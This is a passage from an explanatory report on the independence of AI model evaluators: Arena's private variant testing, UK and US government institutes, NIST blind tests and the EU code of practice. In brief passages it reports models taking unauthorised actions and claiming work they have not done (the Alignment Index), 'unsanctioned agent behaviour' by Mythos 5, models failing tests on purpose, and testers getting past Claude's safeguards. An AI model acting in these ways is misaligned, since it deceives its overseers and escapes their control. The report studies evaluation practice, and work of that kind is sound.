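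"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta in March, just before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. It found 10 from Google on the main site and none from academic laboratories. These counts are estimates because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Arena did not include the figure of 27 in its list of errors in the study.

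Many of the researchers who wrote the study work at Cohere, a developer that has models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear on Arena less often than its rivals. They had a commercial interest in the findings, but an outsider might never have learned that developers could test several variants at once.

Singh and colleagues showed that the rules allowed Meta to release its highest-scoring model, but they do not know whether Meta did so because they could not see the private scores.

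### What the best of 27 is worth

As in the earlier example of 20 model versions, a developer that tests many equally good variants and keeps the top scorer gains partly by luck. On Arena, the luck comes from which people happen to vote on each variant. If the resulting noise in the ratings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* points, the highest of 10 ratings will average about 1.5*s* above the true value, and the highest of 27 about 2*s*.

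The size of *s* depends on the number of votes. For *n* battles against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, it is roughly

*s* ≈ 347 / √*n*

With 1,200 votes per variant, *s* is about 10 points. The best of 10 variants gains about 15 points by luck, and the best of 27 gains about 20. A developer whose model is really 10 points worse than a rival's could test 27 copies of it, release the highest-scoring one, and start 10 points ahead of the rival.

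Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. The difference is indeed only about 1.1 standard errors. But Arena's reply does not answer the objection, because a developer that keeps the higher score benefits from this noise. The experiment also involved only two copies, so it cannot show how much a developer with 27 variants would gain.

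Arena had a stronger case against the study's simulations. Singh and colleagues wrote in one passage that testing 10 variants added about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 added about 50. Arena pointed out that such results depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. The best of 10 variants would gain 100 points only if the scores had a standard deviation of about 65, far more than voting noise would produce.

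Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 for the same case, and ties would reduce this somewhat, so Arena's estimate looks reasonable. The gain also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a variant's score is 20 points too high by chance after 1,200 test votes, and Arena keeps those votes in the calculation, the excess falls to 10 points after 1,200 post-release votes and to 2 points after 10,800. But most of the publicity comes at launch, when the excess is largest.

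Fresh votes do not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues also entered two different candidates for a larger Cohere model. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one. Arena argues that helping a developer find its best model is good, and that any sizeable gain must come from a real improvement.

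This is true if people use the model for the kind of conversation they have on Arena, but less so if voters reward a chatty style that is useless for tasks such as checking a contract. A developer with 27 attempts can search for whatever pleases voters, and more votes from the same kind of people won't show that the model is worse at other work.

### Who receives the users' questions

Private tests also give developers data, since a developer that hosts its own model receives every request that Arena sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving its model. Each extra variant brings in more data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

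Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. One reason was that Arena showed some models much more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to make the site more pleasant to use.

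Arena also objected that the study undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% by Arena's statistics. But the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to count models such as Llama as open.

Old questions are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure what a developer might gain by training on such data, Singh and colleagues made three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in their training mix. They tested each on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, where OpenAI's GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a small Llama model. They also ran MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge:

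| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge slightly declined. The model had therefore improved on Arena-style questions but not in general.

Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result shows nothing about the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings closely match Arena's (a 98.6% correlation). But a test can rank ordinary models well and still exaggerate the quality of a model trained on similar prompts, because that model may learn which answers the judge scores highly. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps, but does not establish that it would double a model's win rate with human voters.

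Sharing battle data with developers also creates a risk between competitors, because the record of a battle includes the other model's answer. In its March 2024 rules, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, reserved the right to label the opponent "anonymous" in the data it gave to developers. The label hides the name of a rival's unreleased model, but the developer can still study that model's answers.

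### What Arena accepted and refused

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to:

- publish every score permanently, including those of private variants
- set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each developer
- retire open and closed models at equal rates
- choose models for battles in a way that reduces uncertainty in the ranking fastest
- publish a full list of retired models

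They asked for a list because they had found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its score from old questions while its rivals are scored on new ones. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through, as the mix of questions changed, reordered the ranking.

Arena denied having a secret policy or favouring large companies. It said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine pre-release models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. These figures count against the charge of favouritism, although at least four of Cohere's tests were part of the study.

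However, Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. This suggests that this was not clear from the earlier rules. A small laboratory could easily have assumed it had only one attempt.

In an early response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so a developer cannot release one model and report a higher score from another. Willison objected that this misses the main complaint, since a developer can test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. The published score then belongs to the released model, but readers don't know how many others the developer discarded.

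Arena adopted some of the suggestions. It now keeps a public list of retired models. It had also planned that if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, a model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule that took effect on September 18, 2025 is broader but vaguer. Any model that Arena first tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes. The tag is a warning about selection, but it looks the same whether the developer tested two variants or 27.

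### The rules in 2026

The rules now address what happened with Llama 4. A model must be generally available to appear on the leaderboard. A developer that wants a score slightly earlier must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, version of April 30) also requires such a developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and to keep the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days. If the two models differ, Arena removes the score until it can test again. Meta could still enter a customised chat model, but it would have to release that same model to keep its place on the leaderboard.

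Private testing continues. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a test of an unreleased model runs until it has enough votes for a stable rating, at least 1,000, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results and takes the model off the site. Information about an unreleased model reaches people as follows:

| | Voters | The developer | The public |
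|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | those in their own battles | yes | only if Arena includes them in shared data |
| Who made the model | no | yes | only if the developer reveals it |
| The score | no | yes | only if the developer releases the model |
| Scores of discarded variants | no | yes | no |

No rule requires Arena or the developer to publish the last row. The developer can also stop a private test that is going badly, but nobody can pause or end the test of a public model. An employee who sees the private score could bet on the public ranking.

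There is a reasonable case for keeping these scores private. If Arena published the rating of every unfinished model, competitors could follow a developer's progress week by week, and developers might go back to testing only in-house. Arena could still publish the number of variants without their scores. A reader who saw "best of 27" beside a new rating would know to discount it by up to about two standard errors.

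Arena could also restart the vote count at release, which would remove the luck immediately. It has the means to do this, because in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, though Arena gave no reason in the changelog. Restarting the count would delay a new model's rating by perhaps a few days.

### Paid by the companies it ranks

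Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company, Arena Intelligence, in April 2025, and it has since raised $450 million. In January 2026, a funding round led by the venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office valued the company, then called LMArena, at $1.7 billion, according to its announcement (LMArena, 2026). A later round, led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, valued it at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

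None of the named investors is a frontier developer, so Arena has no tie as close as Scale AI's to Meta. But venture funds can also hold shares in AI developers, and Arena's leaderboard policy does not require it to disclose such holdings.

Arena's customers are a more obvious source of pressure. Since September 2025 Arena has sold evaluations based on its users' feedback, and it names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations. By June 2026 this business was bringing in $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). Customers pay by usage, so a developer that tests 27 variants may pay Arena more than one that tests three, which gives Arena a financial reason not to adopt the limit Singh and colleagues proposed.

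When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, including those awaiting release, regardless of its commercial interests. Its staff have less room to favour a customer than those of a firm that writes test reports, because the public casts the votes. LMArena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the results.

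Chatbot Arena's staff still decide which votes to filter out and how often each model appears. In May 2026 they began to count votes from a new kind of battle, which starts partway through a conversation with a single model. They found that these battles favoured models from the company whose model had given the earlier answers, and corrected for this. The correction seems sensible, but it shows that the ratings depend on choices by people whose salaries come partly from the companies whose models they rank.

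In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work they have not done. OpenAI's models led the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. If developers can test variants privately on this index too, they could release the one that voters or automated checks catch least often, which might be either the most honest variant or the one whose failures are hardest to detect.

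## The British and American government institutes: testers bound by public-service law

Arena gets part of its income from the companies it ranks. A government can instead pay its testers out of taxes and prosecute them if they leak a developer's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test unreleased models under this arrangement, although neither can force a developer to hand one over.

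### Two institutes and their agreements

The British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023. It had about 200 staff by June 2026, according to its job advert *Director AISI*. The American institute, CAISI, also dates from 2023 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Both were called an "AI Safety Institute" until 2025.

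Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five as all the major American frontier labs, which leaves out Meta. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

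The list of developers working with the British institute is harder to establish. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with UK AISI. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced one in May 2026. Google DeepMind has given the institute pre-release access to Gemini models. It is less clear whether xAI and Meta have done the same. When a member of Parliament asked about this in January, the AI minister, Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models it can test, because of commercial and security sensitivities (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

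That answer, like METR's standard responses, works only if nobody makes exceptions, and British officials have made several. In June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had seen Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government confirmed a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and one of Gemini 4 Argon in October. After these confirmations, a refusal to discuss another model begins to suggest that the institute has not tested it.

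### From joint tests to American tests first

According to UK AISI, the two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Their first joint test was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and their second was of OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, and the American team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

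The developers saw the findings before release. The public got them on November 19 and December 18, about four weeks and two weeks after the respective models were released. The institutes called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. UK AISI also wanted more from developers than it was getting, including models trained without safeguards and a guarantee that nobody would log its questions. NIST reports that developers now frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

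UK AISI tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, again as one of only a handful of organisations with access before release. It found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, and this main conclusion became public within the month. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports the finding and says the government had written to business leaders about the threat by April 16. In 2024 anyone could check the institutes' claims about Claude 3.5 Sonnet to some extent by running public tests on the model, but Anthropic released Mythos only to approved partners, so most readers had to rely on UK AISI's account.

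Later in the year UK AISI also published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without letting the institute test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. That points to a cause other than punishment for an unflattering report, although the earlier argument about repeat access would predict such punishment.

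More evidence for that cause came three weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official who told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". But UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same period. The American tests of Astra may already have finished, or the policy may have been less uniform than the official suggested.

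The United States relented in October after Narayan lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In 2024, when the institutes tested side by side, the question of who saw results first concerned the developer and the public, but by 2026 it also concerned which government tested first.

### What the law adds to a contract

A private tester's duties come mostly from contracts and an employer's policy, but a federal employee at CAISI is also subject to criminal law. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take a substantial personal part in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests or those of their spouse, their minor children, or any organisation with which they are negotiating about a job.

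At CAISI, section 208 would apply to the former Alder employee whom AEF-1's checklist missed, because Alder's offer to take him back would count as a conflict of interest unless he turned it down. Section 208 does not cover the shares he had given to his sister. But separate federal ethics rules generally keep employees off matters involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

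Section 208 has gaps. Regulations exempt small holdings of listed shares, so a tester could keep a few Alphabet shares while testing Gemini. The exemption does not cover shares in an unlisted developer, so a tester could not keep any while testing that developer's models. The section also applies only if the matter has a direct and predictable effect on the employee's finances. Since CAISI cannot block a release, a lawyer could argue that a voluntary test has no such effect.

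The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the same title, forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work unless the law authorises it. The penalties include up to a year in prison and the loss of the job.

UK AISI's job adverts refer applicants to the Civil Service Code, which forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. A separate management code requires them to declare shares that they or their immediate family hold if their official position could benefit those holdings. Their department can then tell them to sell. The Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalises some leaks, but only on certain subjects, including security, defence, international relations and crime. It might cover a leaked method for using a model to break into computer networks, but probably not a leaked release date.

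| | Private tester | US federal employee | British civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks a developer's secret | the developer can end access and sue | prison or a fine, and dismissal | discipline or dismissal; prison if the 1989 Act applies |
| Owns shares in the developer | depends on the employer's policy | must stay out of the matter, unless exempt or granted a waiver | must declare relevant shares and follow the department's instructions |
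| Later works for the developer | usually free to, unless a contract forbids it | free to, but may never lobby the government on a specific matter they handled | may need permission for up to two years |

Under an NDA, Alder decides whether to sue, and it may prefer to overlook a small leak by a tester who writes friendly reports. A prosecutor enforcing the public rules doesn't depend on Alder's goodwill. Those rules also don't include a non-disparagement promise like the one METR's founder had signed with OpenAI.

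However, these laws can make it harder to warn the public. An official who thinks a developer's secret reveals a serious danger risks prosecution for publishing it, and the Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence. Citizens can request documents from a public body but not from METR, though freedom-of-information laws in both countries have exemptions for commercial secrets.

Government testing can involve many more people than a silo like METR's. CAISI's agreements let evaluators from across government take part and allow work in classified settings. An interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. The extra people can catch mistakes, but some may work for departments that buy the developer's products or are in dispute with it. The conflict-of-interest laws mainly bind government employees, so when an institute brings in a private firm, as the American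 one did with Scale AI, the firm's staff are largely bound by contract instead.

### Testers who came from the developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits heavily from the industry it tests. In mid-2026 its *About* page listed a chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team and was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute says working closely with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Staff who have worked at those companies will understand what they are shown, but they may also have friends, shares or career prospects there.

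The most detailed public rules concern Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became the institute's first chair in June 2023. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register kept by the institute's parent department, he owned stakes in Anthropic and three other companies within the institute's remit. He sold three of the stakes, including the one in Anthropic, and arranged to receive no personal gain from the fourth. He agreed to recuse himself from purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned in the role with his outside businesses.

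Each stake's sale price was its value on the date Hogarth became chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 that June and £300,000 when a buyer was found, he would receive £100,000. This removed the incentive to favour the company as soon as he became chair, even if an unlisted stake took a year to sell. Under an ordinary order to sell, he would have gained from good news about the company before the sale.

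He kept working for the investment firm Plural, where he recused himself from decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. But if he stepped out whenever Plural discussed a certain start-up, his colleagues could at least infer that the institute considered it relevant.

UK AISI has no comparable public rule for the people who run its tests. Its *Careers* page mentions security vetting, secondments (temporary loans of staff from another employer) and consulting contracts. The page does not cover shares, recusal, later jobs or whether a developer may second its own employees. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for cybersecurity testers, is similar. The institute may have internal rules, and general civil service rules apply to its employees. CAISI does not appear to have published its own staff rules either, although federal law covers more of these matters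 there.

Officials who comply strictly with conflict-of-interest rules may still lose their jobs over ties to a developer. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to direct CAISI. He lost the post after four days. The *Washington Post*, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons.

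If the officials feared that Burns would be lenient, the usual remedy would have been to recuse him from tests of Anthropic's models and put someone else in charge of them. His removal suggests that a government tester can be independent of a developer and still depend on politicians who are hostile to that developer. If CAISI issued a harsh report on its models, Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether that hostility had influenced it, though there is no public evidence that the dispute has affected any test.

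Public officials who take jobs with AI developers can also have conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Matt Clifford took a lobbying role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. Anthropic said he would recuse himself from ARIA business involving the company, but he resigned from ARIA within days. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked the responsible minister what safeguards the department had agreed and whether it would review its rules on such moves.

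When former officials apply to join a company, the British system considers how old their knowledge is. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* says that the former prime minister had gone 14 months without access to official information, which made what he knew less likely to be current, but that it was hard to show all of it was obsolete. Some of a UK AISI tester's knowledge would become outdated faster than the rest. A secret test score loses most of its value once the model is public, but an insight into how a developer trains its models could help a competitor for years.

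### Tests that nobody outside has seen

NIST also runs a programme that depends less on the testers' character. In July 2026 its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI, launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Participants join as either data providers or model providers (NIST, 2026). A data provider submits a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, which NIST tests on those tasks without showing the developer the data.

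Suppose a hospital has unpublished genetic data and wants to know which model interprets it best. It gives NIST the data and the correct answers. Alder submits its model, NIST runs it in a closed environment, and Alder learns how its model and the others did. Alder can't train on the questions because they never reach its computers, whereas SecureBio's questions do.

With blind data, NIST and the hospital know what the test contains and Alder doesn't. This reverses the usual information asymmetry, but only for the test. Alder still knows how it trained the model and whether it has a better one in reserve.

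Blind testing has drawbacks. Developers can't point out mistakes in an answer key they have never seen, and such mistakes can be common, as they were in FrontierMath. Ties between the data provider and a developer also become a risk. If the hospital's data scientist has a job offer from Alder, the questions could leak before NIST receives them. NIST also has to protect both sides' secrets. It promises in its *FAQs* to treat data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material.

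A frontier developer may not trust even a government agency with its weights. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to research ways to address this with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data that its owners do not want to share, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

AITE is still small. It started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from one model. NIST warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to generalize to new ones. NIST plans to publish named scores with measures of uncertainty, which would give developers less privacy than Arena does. But developers volunteer for AITE, so a company that expects a poor score can choose not to take part.

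### Can a volunteer be held to account?

The same weakness affects pre-release access, because a developer that can refuse a test can also set terms for it. In January, Narayan (2026) was asked what the government could do to stop the release of a model that UK AISI found could help make weapons. He named laws on particular sectors, such as public procurement, and the institute's partnership with developers, but no power to delay a release.

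Westminster Brief reported that Anneliese Dodds, a Labour member of Parliament, objected that pre-release analysis by UK AISI had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The institute concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so the example is less damaging to it than it sounds. But the example does show that having a government tester can reassure people about harms it doesn't study.

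American testing is also voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, and the White House finished it by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By September 10 the White House had not published the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public could not tell what, if anything, developers had agreed to.

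The institutes reply that cooperation gets results. NIST says its agreements have led to information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, and are flexible enough to let it respond quickly as AI advances. UK AISI says it talks to developers every day. Developers have fixed problems that both institutes found before release, which lends the reply some support. A company forced to admit inspectors might give them only what the law required, without raw reasoning or candid technical advice. The reply is weaker when a developer declines to cooperate, because the benefits then disappear just when an independent test might matter most.

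A public institute should at least answer to elected representatives, but Britain's has been slow to do so. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and had no reply until September, when it was offered a date on which members would be away.

The September dispute over access complicates the objection, since the American government seems to have set the terms. It had intervened even more forcefully in June, when it required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models. In response, a paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts.

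That would protect UK AISI if a developer changed its mind, but not if the US government did. Narayan conceded in October that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain could instead make testing compulsory for any model sold there, along the lines of the legal duties that the EU and Illinois have adopted. If the US government then forbade an American developer to share a model, the developer would have to keep that model off the British market.

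## The EU code of practice and Illinois's audit law: independence as a legal duty

The British and American institutes test a model only if its developer agrees. The EU and the US state of Illinois include outside scrutiny in their rules for developers. The EU's rules mainly concern tests of individual models, while Illinois requires a yearly audit of the company. Both restrict which outsiders count as independent, but their criteria differ enough that a tester could qualify under one and not the other.

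### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, with a statement from the experts who chaired the drafting. They assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers.

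Before putting such a model on the EU market, a developer must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must run its own tests for each and have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions.

One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the developer has found acceptable. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no change that would materially raise the risk. This saves evaluators from retesting every small update. The developer makes the comparison but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

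The other exception applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This could happen often. Suppose that ten developers each release four models a year, and each model needs an outside test for all four dangers. That makes 160 evaluations. If each occupies a team for 20 of the year's 220 working days, the industry needs

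160 × 20 / 220 ≈ 15 teams

working full-time on nothing else. The exception could also reward a developer for setting harsh terms. An evaluator who needs confidential information qualifies only after agreeing to protect it, so a developer could demand an NDA so broad that every good tester declines, then report that it found nobody suitable. The AI Office would have to ask for the draft contract to discover this.

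*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. This test is broader than AEF-1's ban on financial control, because a firm can depend on a client that doesn't control it. But the definition doesn't forbid fees, and it sets no numerical limit on the share of a firm's income that may come from one developer.

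It also means a developer could let an evaluator reach its own conclusions and still block the report. The code partly addresses this by having developers send evaluators' reports to the AI Office in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publication. However, this applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the developer may have written those obligations.

Evaluators who test a model after its release have clearer rights. If they follow the developer's procedure for reporting weaknesses, the developer can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. It also can't retaliate against them by legal or technical means, though it could still choose a different evaluator next time.

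### Time, access and logs

The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither case proves a breach, because the 20 days are an example and a narrow question may take less time. Evaluators should also get enough computing power for long runs and repeats, relevant information such as past test results, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

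When evaluators test a model before release, the developer may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their express permission. UK AISI had wanted a guarantee like this in 2024, and it would help SecureBio keep its holdout questions secret. After release, the developer may store and study test results to assess and reduce risk, but still needs permission to train on them.

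An evaluator can't easily check that a developer has kept no logs. The code relies on the developer's word, whereas a secure enclave would enforce the rule technically. The rule also creates a security risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, and a developer that keeps no record of the requests is less likely to notice. The developer could still count the requests, which might reveal a stolen key but not what the thief requested.

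The AI Office sees much more than the public. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer owes the office a report without redactions, unless national security law requires some, though the office may tolerate a delay of up to 15 business days. The report has to contain all results relevant to the risks and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents the developer from picking flattering examples, but five is a small number. If 10% of a model's answers were dangerous, the chance that five samples would include none of them is

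0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The office can ask for more samples, but the developer can release the model without the office's approval.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

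The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act. The Act requires tests of the most advanced models but does not clearly require outsiders to run them, so Meta, which has not signed, has a weaker duty than rivals that have. Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, which might well not meet the code's definition of independence if it tested a Meta model, but Meta has not promised to use that definition.

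The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

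The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, the larger of which concerned copyright and training data. The other covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models, though the Commission has not named those developers. Asking about external evaluations is a reasonable place to start, since a signatory that used no external evaluators will have to explain which exception it relied on.

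The office has few people to read the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the office's evaluation unit at 36 staff, compared with about 200 at UK AISI. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had backed a proposal for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone.

Under a regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and may demand access to the model, including its source code. The detailed procedure took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that, in a draft, the Commission planned to consider experts' contractual relationships when judging their independence, and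 to require them to stay independent throughout the appointment. The developer can't decide whether these experts are appointed again, but they may still hope to work for the developer one day.

### Three levels of access

The code asks for "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. It accepts practices at three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

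| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | black-box: send requests and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | minimal | small updates and low-risk models | misuse of a version without safeguards |
| AL2, state of the art | grey-box: limited view of the internals, such as the probability of each word | substantial | large jumps in ability | clues to the model's size and design |
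| AL3, more innovative | white-box: full view of the internals, and permission to train the model further | comprehensive | step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test | theft, tampering and imitation |

With black-box access, an evaluator can establish that a model is able to do something dangerous, because one good demonstration is enough. It is much harder to establish that the model is unable to do it. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times will see nothing with probability

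0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Millions of customers would see the answer quite often. The model's written reasoning helps somewhat because it can show whether the model refused a task or tried and failed.

A grey-box evaluator may be able to read the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of the dangerous answer. Multiplying these gives the figure of one in 10,000 without waiting for the answer to appear. But a model can word the same instructions in countless ways, and the evaluator can check only the wordings they think of. The evaluator can also use these probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture, which a competitor would like to know.

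With white-box access, the evaluator can fine-tune the model, which the team that tested GPT-4 could not do. If a model fails a chemistry test on purpose, a little training on similar questions might make it pass. But white-box access doesn't show whether the developer has a better model that it hasn't shared, or whether its account of the training is complete.

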